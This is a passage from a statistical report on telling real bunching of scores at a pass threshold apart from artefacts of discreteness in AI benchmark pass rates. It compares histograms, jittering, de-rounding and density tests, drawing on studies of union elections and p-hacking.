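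Knuth treats this failure as a useful warning. If the limit for very many bins is higher than the best value for a moderate number, the discrete steps in the data are a stronger feature than the overall shape. Knuth and colleagues used this check when a small region of the North Atlantic caused artefacts in their study of cloud cover and El Niño, and found that the stored cloud values there were too heavily rounded. An analyst who receives AI scores without knowing the number of repeats could use the same check, although listing the distinct scores is quicker. To get a usable histogram from rounded data, Knuth recommends jittering, which means adding a small random number to each value.

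### Smoothed curves

Kernel smoothing replaces the bars with a curve, made by drawing a small hump over each score and adding the humps together. The bandwidth, which sets the width of the humps, largely determines how the curve looks. With bell-shaped humps and evenly spread scores, a bandwidth of a quarter of the spacing between attainable scores makes the curve 3.7 times as high at each attainable score as it is halfway between two. If one of those scores is the threshold, the curve has a peak there and a trough just below. With a bandwidth of half the spacing, the curve is only 3% higher at the attainable scores than halfway between them.

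Software often chooses the bandwidth by cross-validation, which leaves out each data point in turn and checks how well a curve through the others predicts it. This method fails when many values repeat. If 99 other tasks have exactly the same score as the one left out, the best prediction is an extremely narrow hump at that score. *Indirect Cross-validation for Density Estimation* (Savchuk, Hart and Sheather, 2008) cites a result that, with bell-shaped humps, the method chooses a bandwidth of zero once the number of tied pairs exceeds 0.27 times the number of data points. For 900 tasks the limit is 243 tied pairs, and 100 tasks at each of nine scores produce 44,550.

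Much less rounding than that can cause trouble. Żychaluk and Patil (2006), in *A cross-validation method for data with ties in kernel density estimation*, drew 50 values from a bell curve, and cross-validation chose a bandwidth of 0.93. When they rounded the values to a grid with steps of 0.06, which created about 25 tied pairs, the chosen bandwidth fell to 0.009, the smallest they had allowed.

Savchuk and colleagues show the problem in the credit scores of people who defaulted on their mortgages, reported in whole points. Cross-validation again gave zero as the best bandwidth, and even the best bandwidth above zero, 2.84 points, left the curve far too jagged. Many lenders used 620 as the minimum score for a loan, so a reader might have mistaken a wiggle near 620 for an effect of that rule. Savchuk and colleagues' own method, which uses a different hump shape to choose the bandwidth, produced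 a smooth curve with one peak near 675.

A smoothing method that works for credit scores rounded to the nearest point is still a poor choice when there are only nine possible pass rates. Any bandwidth wide enough to merge the nine humps also blurs the threshold. The humps are symmetrical, so half the area of a pile at exactly 0.5 appears below 0.5, among the failures. Similarly, half the area of the pile at 1 appears above 1, where no score is possible. In the U-shaped example, where 564 of 1,000 items are at 1, the curve would place the equivalent of 282 items above 1.

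### Items with different numbers of repeats

No single bin width suits items with different numbers of repeats. To treat items with three and four repeats equally, the width must be a multiple of both 1/3 and 1/4, and the smallest such width is 1, the whole scale. In the earlier mixture, items have from 3 to 10 repeats in equal shares, and pass rates are uniformly distributed. With bins 0.1 wide, 6.0% of items fall in the bin just below the pass mark of 0.5, and 9.6% fall in the bin that starts at 0.5. The the second bar is 60% taller, mainly because it includes the spike at exactly 0.5.

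Separate histograms for each n avoid this, since each can have one bar per attainable score, but every plot has fewer items. Splitting a mixture of 1,000 items evenly among eight plots leaves 125 in each. In the plot for ten repeats, an average bar has about 11 items, with a standard deviation of about 3. An excess of four items at the threshold would look like chance in any one plot, even if all eight plots had it and the total excess was 32.

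Wide bins group more items together, which reduces the artefact but doesn't remove it. With bins a third of the scale wide, the two bars beside the pass mark hold 26.4% and 31.5% of the items. The upper bar is still taller because all the items at exactly 0.5 fall in it.

Wide bars can also hide real bunching. Suppose 2,100 tasks have 20 runs each and are spread evenly over the 21 attainable scores, with a pass mark of 0.5. Someone then re-runs the tasks with nine passes and lifts 25 of them to ten. With one score per bar, the bars on either side of the pass mark hold 75 and 125 tasks, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 2,500 times. With five scores per bar, they hold 475 and 525. Chance would produce that difference about one time in nine, so an analyst would have little reason to look further.

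### Twenty bins for union elections

DiNardo and Lee (2004), in *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers*, faced the same problem with votes when they compared American workplaces where a union had narrowly won an election with those where it had narrowly lost. Their larger sample had 27,560 elections, averaging 89 votes each. A union needed more than half the votes to win, so a tie was a loss. They used only elections with at least 20 votes and plotted the results in 20 bins, the most that would suit an election with 20 votes.

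Choosing 20 bins did not solve the "integer" problem. An election with an even number of votes can end at exactly 50%, but if it has fewer than 100 votes, it cannot end between 50% and 51%. Election size therefore jumps at the threshold for purely arithmetical reasons, and someone comparing narrow wins with narrow losses could mistake this jump for a real difference between workplaces.

When the number of votes was even, they subtracted half a vote's share (0.5 divided by the number of votes) from the share in favour. With 50 votes, this changes the share for 25 votes in favour from 0.50 to 0.49, and for 26 from 0.52 to 0.51. They did not adjust elections with an odd number of votes, because those results are already symmetrical around one half. They then sorted the shares into bins 0.05 wide.

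Most AI thresholds say "at least", so a score of exactly 0.5 passes and the half step has to go upwards. With eight runs, 4/8 becomes 0.5625 and 3/8 becomes 0.4375. The same idea works for any threshold if the analyst plots

```
(passes − required count + 0.5) / n
```

The adjusted value is zero midway between the last failing count and the first passing count, whatever n is. In the mixture of 3 to 10 repeats, with a pass mark of 0.5 and bins one-third wide, the bars on either side of zero each hold 27.8% of the items, compared with 26.4% and 31.5% without the adjustment. The adjustment balances the bars at the threshold, but bins further away can still hold different numbers of attainable scores, and wide bins still hide bunching.

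### Counting whole passes from the required count

Another option is to plot how many passes each item is above or below its required count, without dividing by n. An item that just passes is at 0, and one that falls a single pass short is at −1. This removes the integer problem. DiNardo and Lee took this approach in an earlier version of their study, comparing unions that won by one vote with those that lost by one, and the results were similar.

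It also changes which items appear near the threshold. One vote is a small share of a large election, so large workplaces tend to land further from zero. When DiNardo and Lee plotted the average size of workplaces against the margin in votes, the result was a pronounced U. For 1,000 items from the mixture of repeats, with a pass mark of 0.5, the histogram looks like this:

```
passes from
required count   items
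-5   ##                 24
-4   #####              53
-3   #########          92
-2   ###############   148
-1   ###############   148
 0   ###############   148   <- just passes
+1   ###############   148
+2   ############      117
+3   #######            71
+4   ####               38
+5   #                  11
```

The bars at −1 and 0 are equal, as they should be when pass rates are uniform. But the histogram has a broad hump around the threshold, because an item with three repeats is never far from its required count. An analyst should compare the bars next to the threshold with each other and ignore the hump. The plot also doesn't show the size of a near miss, since one pass is a third of the score for an item with three repeats and a tenth for an item with ten.

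A high threshold can create a false spike even in this plot. With a threshold of 0.8, an item with four runs has to pass all four, and every item that does lands at exactly 0. On the U-shaped benchmark from the previous section, 61% of the four-run items land there. Items that must pass every run therefore need a separate plot.

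## Jittering the scores

Smoothed curves and density tests work poorly when many items share the same score. Jittering breaks these ties by adding a small random number to each score, which spreads the tied items around their original score. Adding the wrong amount of noise, or cutting the jittered scores in the wrong place, can create a false jump or hide a real one.

When all items have n repeats, the noise should be uniform and exactly as wide as the spacing between attainable scores. It then runs from −1/(2n) to 1/(2n). With five runs per task the spacing is 0.2, so each score moves by up to 0.1 in either direction. This code adds the noise to the number of passes and then divides:

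```
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)     # fixed seed
n = 5
noise = rng.uniform(-0.5, 0.5, len(passes))
jittered = (passes + noise) / n    # passes = whole numbers, 0 to 5
```

### How wide the noise should be

Suppose 600 tasks have five runs each, with 100 tasks at each of the six attainable scores. With the correct width, the tasks at 0.6 fill the space from 0.5 to 0.7 and the tasks at 0.8 fill the space from 0.7 to 0.9. This table gives the average number of tasks in part of the histogram for three widths:

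| Bin | Noise up to ±0.05 | Noise up to ±0.1 | Noise up to ±0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0 | 50 | 67 |

Noise that is too narrow leaves the gaps in place, while noise that is too wide makes neighbouring scores overlap and adds bumps to the histogram at 0.7 and 0.9, which no task scored. Wide noise also mixes tasks that meet the threshold with tasks that miss it. If the threshold is 0.8, a sixth of the tasks with four passes end up below 0.7, among the tasks with three.

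Noise of up to ±0.2 is harder to spot. The middle of the histogram is level again because every point there gets tasks from two scores, but a quarter of the tasks with four passes now fall below 0.7.

Nagler (2017), in *A generic approach to nonparametric function estimation with mixed data*, gives the exact condition for jittering to preserve the shares of whole-number values, such as counts of passes. The noise distribution must have a height of 1 at zero, and the noise must always be smaller in size than some limit below 1. The height of the jittered distribution at each whole number then equals the share of items with that value, whatever the shares are. Uniform noise from −0.5 to 0.5 meets the condition. The narrow and wide noise in the table do not, because their heights at zero are 2 and two thirds.

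Other noise shapes also qualify, including some with sloping edges that extend into the ranges of neighbouring scores. These sloping shapes avoid sharp steps in the jittered distribution, but they are a poor choice near a threshold. With one that Nagler plots, about 5% of the items at the lowest passing score would end up on the failing side.

### The ends of the scale

Centred noise pushes some scores below 0 or above 1. With five runs per task, tasks with no passes spread from −0.1 to 0.1, and those with five passes spread from 0.9 to 1.1. The noise can therefore produce a pass rate of 1.07, which looks like a mistake that needs fixing.

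Both of the obvious fixes for values above 1 distort the histogram. Changing them to exactly 1 puts half of the perfect tasks back into a spike. Using noise that only points inwards spreads the perfect tasks over half the usual width, which doubles the height of the histogram there. That would matter a lot on a U-shaped benchmark, where many items score 1. It is better to leave the values out of range and explain them in a note on the plot.

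Inward noise makes sense for rounded measurements. A p-value printed as 0.00 was somewhere between 0 and 0.005, a range half as wide as that of a p-value printed as 0.01, so it should get half the space. But when a task has no passes in five runs, zero is the exact count, and if pass rates are uniformly distributed, it is as common as any other count, so it should get the same space.

### Where to cut the jittered scores

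The most damaging mistake is to apply the stated threshold to the jittered scores. With five runs and a rule of "at least 0.8", a task with four passes scores exactly 0.8. Noise centred on zero moves half of these tasks below 0.8, so they look like failures.

To see the effect on real bunching, take the same 600 tasks and suppose that someone re-runs those with three passes and lifts 40 of them to four. There are now 60 tasks at 0.6 and 140 at 0.8. An analyst compares the number of jittered scores on each side of a cut:

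| Cut | Distance covered on each side | Tasks below | Tasks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 120 |

The jump is obvious at either distance when the cut is at 0.7. When the cut is at 0.8, the jump shrinks to 100 against 120 at the longer distance and disappears at the shorter one, because there the analyst is comparing two halves of the same group of tasks.

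Like a bin edge, the cut belongs midway between the required count and the count below it:

```
cut = (required count − 0.5) / n
```

For five runs, this gives (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.7 for "at least 0.8" and (5 − 0.5)/5 = 0.9 for "more than 0.8".

The cut also has to move when no possible score lies on the threshold. With eight runs and a threshold of 0.8, a task needs seven passes, so the cut moves to 6.5/8 = 0.8125. Cutting at 0.8 would count a tenth of the tasks with six passes as successes.

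Another solution is to add only positive noise, between 0 and 1/n. With five runs, scores for three passes are then spread from 0.6 to 0.8 and scores for four passes from 0.8 to 1, so the cut can stay at 0.8. In general, the cut goes at the required number of passes divided by n. This noise raises every score by half a spacing on average, or 0.1 with five runs, so averages should use the original scores.

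### Items with different numbers of repeats

When n varies, each group of items needs its own width of noise. Centred noise then overshoots the ends of the scale by a different amount in each group, and the pooled histogram falls away in steps at both ends. Upward noise with a different divisor avoids this. For an item with k passes in n runs, the analyst draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

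```
(k + u) / (n + 1)
```

If pass rates are uniform, the result is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, whatever n is. For any x between 0 and 1, the result is below x when k + u is less than (n + 1)x. Let (n + 1)x = j + r, where j is a whole number and r is the remainder. Items with fewer than j passes always meet this condition, and since each count has a chance of 1/(n + 1), they contribute j/(n + 1) to the probability. Items with exactly j passes meet it when u is below r, which adds r/(n + 1). The total probability is (j + r)/(n + 1), which equals x.

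Since this works for every n, it also works for any mixture of n values. A pooled histogram of items with 3 to 10 repeats will be level, without the tall bars at 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 that unjittered scores produce.

The drawback is that the threshold moves to a different place for each n, equal to the required count divided by n + 1. A threshold of 0.8 moves to 4/6 = 0.667 for five runs and 7/9 = 0.778 for eight.

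Suppose an analyst pools 600 tasks that have five runs with 900 that have eight, and that pass rates are uniform. In each group, someone lifts 40 tasks from one pass short of the required count to exactly that count. Within either group, the count just below the cut then has 60 tasks and the count just above it has 140. After conversion and pooling, the contrast is much weaker:

| Converted score | Tasks without bunching | Tasks with bunching |
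|---|---|---|
| 0.500 to 0.667 | 250 | 210 |
| 0.667 to 0.778 | 167 | 153 |
| 0.778 to 0.833 | 83 | 117 |
| 0.833 to 0.889 | 83 | 103 |

The histogram rises only from 84% to 92% of its expected height at 0.667, the cut for the five-run tasks. It rises more at 0.778, to 140%. With eight values of n, the excess would spread over even more places.

The analyst can realign the cuts at zero by subtracting each item's own cut and plotting (k + u − required count)/(n + 1). In this example, 100 tasks then fall within 0.111 below zero and 233 within the same distance above it, compared with an expected 167 on each side. If there is no bunching, the histogram is level near zero, but it still drops in steps further out, beyond the range of scores possible for some values of n.

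An analyst can also adapt the formula to pass rates that aren't uniform. The score for an item with k passes is then the predicted chance of fewer than k passes plus u times the predicted chance of exactly k. The U-shaped curve for the hospital data puts 26.1% of items below four passes and 3.1% at four, so the items with four passes would spread from 0.261 to 0.292. The histogram is level if the prediction is right. If it isn't level, either the prediction is wrong or something has changed the scores, and you can't tell which from the plot alone.

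### Where the method comes from

Jittering has long been used to stop points on a plot from covering each other. In statistics, Machado and Santos Silva (2005) made influential use of it in *Quantiles for counts* to estimate how the median and other quantiles of a count depend on other variables. (A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data falls.) The standard methods need quantiles that change smoothly, but the median of a count stays at 4 until it jumps to 5.

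Some earlier methods treated each count as a rounded version of a hidden continuous quantity. Machado and Santos Silva instead smoothed the data artificially so that researchers could use standard techniques. In the procedure, as described in lecture slides by Ramalho, researchers add a uniform random number between 0 and 1 to each count, estimate as usual, and convert the result back to the original scale.

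The noise has to fit the gaps between values. *Mid-quantile regression for discrete responses* (2019) notes that jittering requires neighbouring values to be equally spaced. Pass counts are equally spaced, but scores from a weighted rubric may not be. The small rubric with weights of 3, 3 and 2 has scores at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.625. Noise just wide enough to fill the first gap leaves half of the second empty. An analyst can number the attainable scores in order and jitter those numbers, but the plot then no longer shows how far apart the scores are.

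Nagler extended the theory to many other methods that make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A method that fits a particular curve, such as a bell curve, can give wrong answers on jittered data no matter how many items there are. Nagler also advises using jittering to estimate something about the original data, and warns against interpreting the jittered distribution on its own. For example, a jittered score of 0.83 isn't a more precise measurement of a task that passed four runs out of five.

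### A staircase instead of spikes

Jittering adds no information about the items. Noise of the correct width turns the spikes into a staircase that is flat around each attainable score, with a step midway between neighbouring scores. The height of each stair depends only on the number of items at that score.

One of these steps falls at the cut, even if nobody has manipulated anything. In the earlier example, three independent raters score each answer from 1 to 5, and the predicted shares are 17.7% of items at an average of 3.33 and 21.2% at 3.67. If the cut is at 3.5, the jittered distribution jumps by about a fifth there. That jump is just part of the rising side of the original distribution's ordinary hump.

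A density test uses only the items within a certain distance of the cut. If this bandwidth is narrower than one stair, the test compares two flat stretches and detects the step between them. With 1,000 items the test might miss it, because the counts of 177 and 212 differ by less than twice what chance typically produces. With 10,000 items the difference is more than five times what chance typically produces, so the test would report a highly significant jump. A wider bandwidth lets the test fit a slope across several stairs, but a scale with six or nine attainable scores has few stairs.

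*Asymptotic analysis of the jittering kernel density estimator* (Nagler, 2017) includes a case where jittering achieves nothing. If an analyst jitters whole-number scores with uniform noise from −0.5 to 0.5, then smooths them with a flat window of the same width, the estimate at each whole number equals the share of items that originally had that score. The window around 4 contains every item with four passes, wherever the noise moved it, and no others.

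Other windows lose some accuracy. Nagler calculates a relative efficiency of about 0.71 for a common rounded window of the same width and a value that half of the items have, so 1,000 jittered items are about as accurate as a count of 710 original items. For nine equally common scores, the same formula gives about 0.82.

A wider window blends neighbouring scores, which flattens a spike. In the example with 60, 140 and 100 tasks at three, four and five passes, a flat window twice as wide gives an estimate of 110 tasks at four passes instead of 140. Widening the window to smooth out the staircase therefore also smooths out some of the bunching.

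### The random seed

Software generates the noise from a starting number called a seed, and a different seed gives a different set of jittered scores. If the noise has the correct width and the cut is midway between two adjacent possible scores, no seed can move an item across the cut. The seed matters when the analyst looks at a narrower range.

Suppose 100 tasks have three passes and 100 have four, and the analyst compares the jittered scores within 0.05 of the cut at 0.7. On average, 25 scores fall on each side. But about one seed in eight gives a difference of at least ten, for instance 20 below and 30 above. Anyone who tried a few seeds could create or remove a jump without changing any results. The analyst should therefore report the seed and choose it before looking at the plot.

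Averaging the histogram over many seeds is safer. The average approaches the staircase, because each task with four passes contributes a quarter of a task to each of the four bins that cover its space. But the random numbers are unnecessary for this, since the analyst can compute those fractions directly or draw one bar for each attainable score.

Nagler's two papers differ in emphasis on averaging the estimate over repeated draws of the noise. In the paper on general methods, Nagler says that averaging can reduce the extra variation the noise causes, but in the analysis of the jittering estimator, Nagler expects no benefit in large samples. For pass counts alone, that expectation is hard to reconcile with the efficiency of 0.71, because averaging over every possible draw recovers the original share of items at each score and so restores the lost accuracy.

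*Mid-quantile regression for discrete responses* describes a variant by Frumento and Salvati that adds 0.5, the average of the noise, to every count. In large samples this works as well as random noise for estimating quantiles, and it needs no seed. But it doesn't remove the spikes from a histogram, because items with equal scores stay tied and the spikes all move right together.

### De-rounding in research on p-hacking

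Researchers who study p-hacking have tested jittering on real data with a threshold. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed, and journals often treat values below 0.05 as significant. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one with the lowest p-value, which can leave too many published values just below 0.05. But papers often round p-values to two decimals, which creates spikes at 0.01, 0.02 and so on, including one at 0.05. Adding noise to undo the rounding is called de-rounding.

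Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2020), in *Detecting p-hacking*, applied several tests to p-values that other researchers had extracted from open-access papers. One was a density test for a jump at 0.05. They ran it on the values as printed and again after adding uniform noise as wide as the rounding unit. Because p-values from the same paper may be related, they also repeated everything on a random subsample with one p-value per paper. These are the p-values from the density test itself:

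| Discipline | Full sample, rounded | Full sample, de-rounded | Subsample, rounded | Subsample, de-rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.113 | 0.571 |
| Chemistry | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| Education | 0.159 | 0.245 | 0.103 | 0.997 |
| Engineering | 0.000 | 0.849 | 0.000 | 0.287 |
| Medicine and health | 0.000 | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.557 |
| Psychology | 0.172 | 0.406 | 0.157 | 0.637 |

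Elliott and colleagues counted a test result below 0.1 as a detection. In the full sample, the test found jumps in four disciplines before de-rounding and only in biology afterwards. In the subsample, it found jumps in three disciplines before de-rounding and only in chemistry afterwards. The chemistry subsample had just 482 p-values, and de-rounding barely changed its result.

The drop in detections doesn't show that de-rounding made the test reliable. Elliott and colleagues prove that de-rounded p-values have a staircase-shaped distribution, and they say density tests are poorly suited to these data because a detection could come from either rounding or p-hacking.

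De-rounding could also remove real jumps along with false ones. It spreads a p-value printed as 0.05 from 0.045 to 0.055, so the threshold sits in the middle of a stair, the same position that hid the bunching when the cut was at 0.8. For p-values, splitting the stair is at least a reasonable guess, because a printed 0.05 might originally have been 0.046 or 0.054. But a task with four passes out of five has a score of exactly 0.8, so the analyst knows which side of the threshold it belongs on.

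De-rounding works better for a different test, which checks whether smaller p-values are at least as common as larger ones. In theory, they should be for many common statistical tests when there is no p-hacking. Rounding can break this pattern, and adding uniform noise restores it. The test found violations in all six disciplines in the full rounded sample, but only in biology, engineering and medicine after de-rounding. Pass rates have no equivalent rule, because their distribution can rise, fall or do both without any manipulation.

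Elliott and colleagues also warn about adding noise on the wrong scale. Many economics papers report a t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.96 usually corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. If an analyst adds uniform noise to rounded t-statistics and then converts them to p-values, those p-values can break the expected pattern even when nobody p-hacked. Similarly, for AI scores, the noise should be added to the count of passes before any other transformation.

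De-rounding can also leave the cause of a spike unresolved. Among 49,838 test results from three economics journals, 427 had a t-statistic of exactly 2, which creates a spike just below a p-value of 0.05. Several tests for p-hacking detected it in the full data as printed, but none did after de-rounding. Elliott and colleagues conclude that the spike mainly explains the detections, but they say the spike could come from coarse reporting, p-hacking, journals' preference for significant results, or a combination.

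### De-rounding without noise

Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proposes a method that uses no random numbers, so everyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. If a paper prints a t-statistic, the analyst uses it unchanged. If the analyst has to calculate it from a rounded estimate and a rounded standard error, the analyst replaces the standard error with the smallest value it could have had before rounding. For example, an estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.50 would normally give 4. The standard error could have been as low as 0.495, so the method gives 4.04.

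Faridani designed this for a new test, which measures how far the smoothed distribution of t-statistics is from the closest one that honest reporting could produce. Rounding can only move that distance by a small amount, and the test includes an allowance for it. Faridani compared this test with others on 19,155 t-statistics from economics papers with four research designs, and on 17,680 results from medical trials. The first three columns of numbers here are p-values from the density test:

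| Data | As printed | Random noise | Smallest standard error | Faridani's test, all treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Instrumental variables | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Difference in differences | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Regression discontinuity | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Medical trials | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

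The density test gives very different results depending on how the analyst handles rounding. With the deterministic method, its p-value goes from 0.03 to 0.99 for regression discontinuity studies but stays near the usual cut-off for difference-in-differences studies. Faridani's test hardly changes. Removing the randomness makes the density test's result repeatable, but it doesn't make the test suitable for rounded data.

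The figures in the random-noise column are averages over 200 draws, and all are between 0.49 and 0.62. If each draw produced a p-value more or less at random, the average would be near 0.5, so we can learn little from these averages about how many individual draws would have shown a jump.

Faridani's method doesn't carry over directly to scores from a few runs, because it assumes that the rounding is fine compared with the random error in each result. Faridani drops any t-statistic with a rounding unit larger than 0.5, or half a standard error. As a rough comparison, an item with a pass rate of 0.5 and eight runs has a standard error of 0.177, and its possible scores are 0.125 apart, which is 0.71 standard errors. The spacing only falls to half a standard error at 16 runs.

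## Testing for an excess at the threshold

A tall bar at the threshold may be due to chance or the ordinary shape of the distribution. The best-known tests for an excess assume a continuous score and can fail badly on averages of a few results. It is better to compare the count at the threshold with the counts beside it, or to simulate the histogram that honest scoring would produce.

### Tests for a continuous score

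McCrary's test sorts the scores into a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which crosses the threshold. It then fits a line to the bar heights on each side, giving the most weight to bars near the threshold, and extends both lines to the threshold. The heights of the lines there estimate how common scores are just above and just below it. The test statistic is the difference between the logarithms of these two heights, divided by the standard error of that difference.

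The test works well on the continuous data it was designed for. In simulations with only 1,000 observations and no manipulation, it raised a false alarm about 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But the mathematics requires a smooth density on each side of the threshold and a bandwidth that shrinks as the dataset grows. With eight runs per item, the attainable scores stay 0.125 apart however many items there are.

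Take the 900 tasks from the start of the report, with 100 at each of nine scores and a threshold of 0.5. With a bandwidth of 0.5, each line can use every score on its side of the threshold. If the bins are very narrow, the estimated density is 1.67 just above the threshold and 0.33 just below. The difference between the logarithms of these densities is about eight standard errors, so the test gives very strong evidence of a jump even though the data are level. This happens because 100 tasks are exactly at the threshold, while the nearest failing tasks are 0.125 below it.

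Moving the cut to 0.4375, midway between three and four passes, gives 0.83 on both sides and removes the false jump. But the test still fails on a U-shaped benchmark. In the hospital example, 68 of 1,000 items score 0.875 and 564 score 1. If the pass mark is 0.875, the cut goes at 0.8125, and with a bandwidth of 0.25 the line through the passing scores slopes up so steeply that its density estimate at the cut is negative. The test can't give a result because a negative density has no logarithm.

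*Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) presents a newer test that does not bin the scores. The software package rddensity runs the test. It computes the share of items at or below each score, then fits a curve to those shares on each side of the threshold. The slope of each curve at the threshold estimates the density on that side, and the test compares the two slopes.

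Here too the score should be continuous, and Cattaneo and colleagues say that the methods can handle discrete scores only under additional assumptions. By default, the bias-corrected estimate uses a cubic curve, which has four coefficients. With eight runs and a threshold of 0.5, there are only four failing scores, so the cubic passes through all four points whatever their values, and no points remain to check whether the curve is sensible.

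The manual for *rddensity* lists an option called massPoints, on by default, which adjusts for values that several items share. The adjustment can't create more distinct values, and the software's other defaults set a minimum of 23 distinct values in each neighbourhood it uses for estimation. With a threshold in the middle of the scale, an item would need 45 runs to provide 23 attainable scores on each side.

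### The binomial test near the cut-off

The same software also runs a simpler test, which counts the items in a small window on each side of the threshold and checks whether the split is consistent with tossing a fair coin. In an example from *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), 53 of 100 items fall on one side. The p-value is 0.62, so there is no sign of an excess. According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), the test works for discrete as well as continuous scores, and its p-value is exact even in small samples.

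Choosing the window is difficult. By default, rddensity starts with a window that holds at least 20 items on each side, then tries wider ones, up to ten in all. On the 900 level tasks, a window reaching 0.125 to each side of 0.5 includes one failing score, 0.375, and two passing scores, 0.5 and 0.625, so the test compares 100 tasks with 200. The analyst can avoid this imbalance by giving the software the number of passes and placing the cutoff midway between two counts, so that each window holds the same number of attainable scores on both sides.

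Even then, a fair coin is the right comparison only if the two counts should be equal. In the hospital example, the fitted curve predicts 42 items at six passes and 68 at seven. Those exact counts would give a binomial p-value of about 0.02 at a threshold of 0.875, even though nobody had manipulated the scores. The software lets the user replace one half with another probability, which here would be 68/110, or 0.62, but the analyst needs a predicted histogram to calculate it.

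### Frandsen's test for discrete scores

Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, proposed a test for discrete scores. The published code, *Tests for Manipulation of Discrete Running Variable*, uses three counts: the number of items at the lowest passing score, at the score just below it and at the score just above it.

If the three counts should lie on a straight line, the middle one should equal the average of its neighbours, which makes it a third of the total. Each of the items in the three groups then has a one-in-three chance of being in the middle group, and the middle count follows a binomial distribution. To allow for some curvature, the user chooses a number K, the largest proportion by which the expected middle count may differ from its neighbours' average. The chance of being in the middle group can then be anywhere from

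```
(1 − K) / (3 − K)   to   (1 + K) / (3 + K)
```

The test rejects only if the middle count is too extreme for every probability in that range.

Suppose 90 items fall one pass short, 140 just pass and 100 have one pass more. That makes 330 items, so with K = 0 the expected middle count is 110, with a standard deviation of 8.6. The observed 140 is 3.5 standard deviations too high. Larger values of K raise the highest count that the smoothness assumption allows:

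| K | Highest probability | Highest expected count | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 110 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.355 | 117 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 124 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.394 | 130 | 0.14 |

So with the same data, the test clearly rejects at K = 0 but does not reject at K = 0.3. At the usual 5% level, it stops rejecting when K is a little above 0.21.

Frandsen applied the test to union representation elections, which DiNardo and Lee had also studied and which a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board, runs. Frandsen found evidence of manipulation in close elections, in favour of employers when Republicans controlled the board and in favour of unions when they did not. This reversal is more persuasive than a spike in the pooled data would be, because the arithmetic of vote shares is the same whichever party is in charge and so cannot explain why the excess moves to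 the other side of the threshold.

### How to justify K

The result depends on the choice of K, and the software provides little guidance on choosing it. The documentation for *rddisttest* (2020) describes K as a "user specified bound" on curvature, lists a default of 0 and uses 0.01 in its example. Those values suit a scale with many finely spaced scores, but when each score comes from only a few repeats, the counts can curve sharply from one score to the next even without manipulation.

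If 1,000 tasks are each run eight times and all have an underlying pass rate of 0.5, the binomial formula predicts 219 tasks with three passes, 273 with four and 219 with five. With K = 0, Frandsen's test gives those counts a p-value of about 0.004.

For independent pass/fail runs, an analyst can calculate how large K would ever need to be. If n is the number of runs and k the required count, the expected count at k can exceed its neighbours' average by at most

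```
K = √[ (k + 1)(n − k + 1) / (k(n − k)) ] − 1
```

For a single item, raising the pass rate makes k + 1 passes more likely relative to k, and k − 1 passes less likely. Relative to the chance of exactly k passes, the average of those two chances is smallest when they are equal, and that case gives the formula. A benchmark averages many such items, so its bar at k can't stand out from the neighboring bars more than it would if every item had the pass rate that makes the two chances equal.

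| Runs | Required count | Largest K needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.05 |

The p-value for counts of 90, 140 and 100 therefore depends on the benchmark's number of runs and required count. With eight runs and a required count of four, K = 0.25 gives a p-value of 0.08, so the excess could have an innocent explanation. With 16 runs and a required count of eight, K = 0.125 gives about 0.01.

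This limit is cautious, since it is reached only when all the items have the same pass rate. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, no allowance for curvature is needed. In the hospital example, the predicted count at four passes is about 5% below the average of its neighbours. An analyst with results from an earlier version of the model can use them to argue for a smaller K, but should choose it before looking at the new counts, because otherwise it is easy to pick the K that gives the preferred answer.

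The middle count has no matching lower limit. At seven passes, the hospital curve predicts 68 items, while the neighbouring counts average 303. The test also rejects when the middle count is too low, so the analyst has to check the direction before treating a rejection as evidence of bunching. The test can't be used if an item must pass every run, because there is then no higher score to compare with.

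The formula does not apply to averaged ratings either. In the earlier example where three raters were unanimous on half the items, 29.8% of items averaged exactly 4, which is 3.5 times the average of the two neighbouring shares. That would require K = 2.5, but the formula for the lowest probability makes no sense when K is above 1. Simulation works better for ratings.

### When items have different numbers of repeats

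Frandsen's code finds the neighbouring scores by their rank among the scores that occur in the data, so it can't be used on a pooled set of items with different numbers of repeats.

In the earlier mixture of 3 to 10 repeats, with 1,000 items at each n and uniform pass rates, about 545 of the 8,000 items score exactly 1/2, and about 100 score each of the neighbouring values, 4/9 and 5/9. With K = 0, the expected count at 1/2 is 248. The actual count is more than twice that, an excess of 23 standard deviations. Even with K = 1, the test allows for only 373 items at 1/2.

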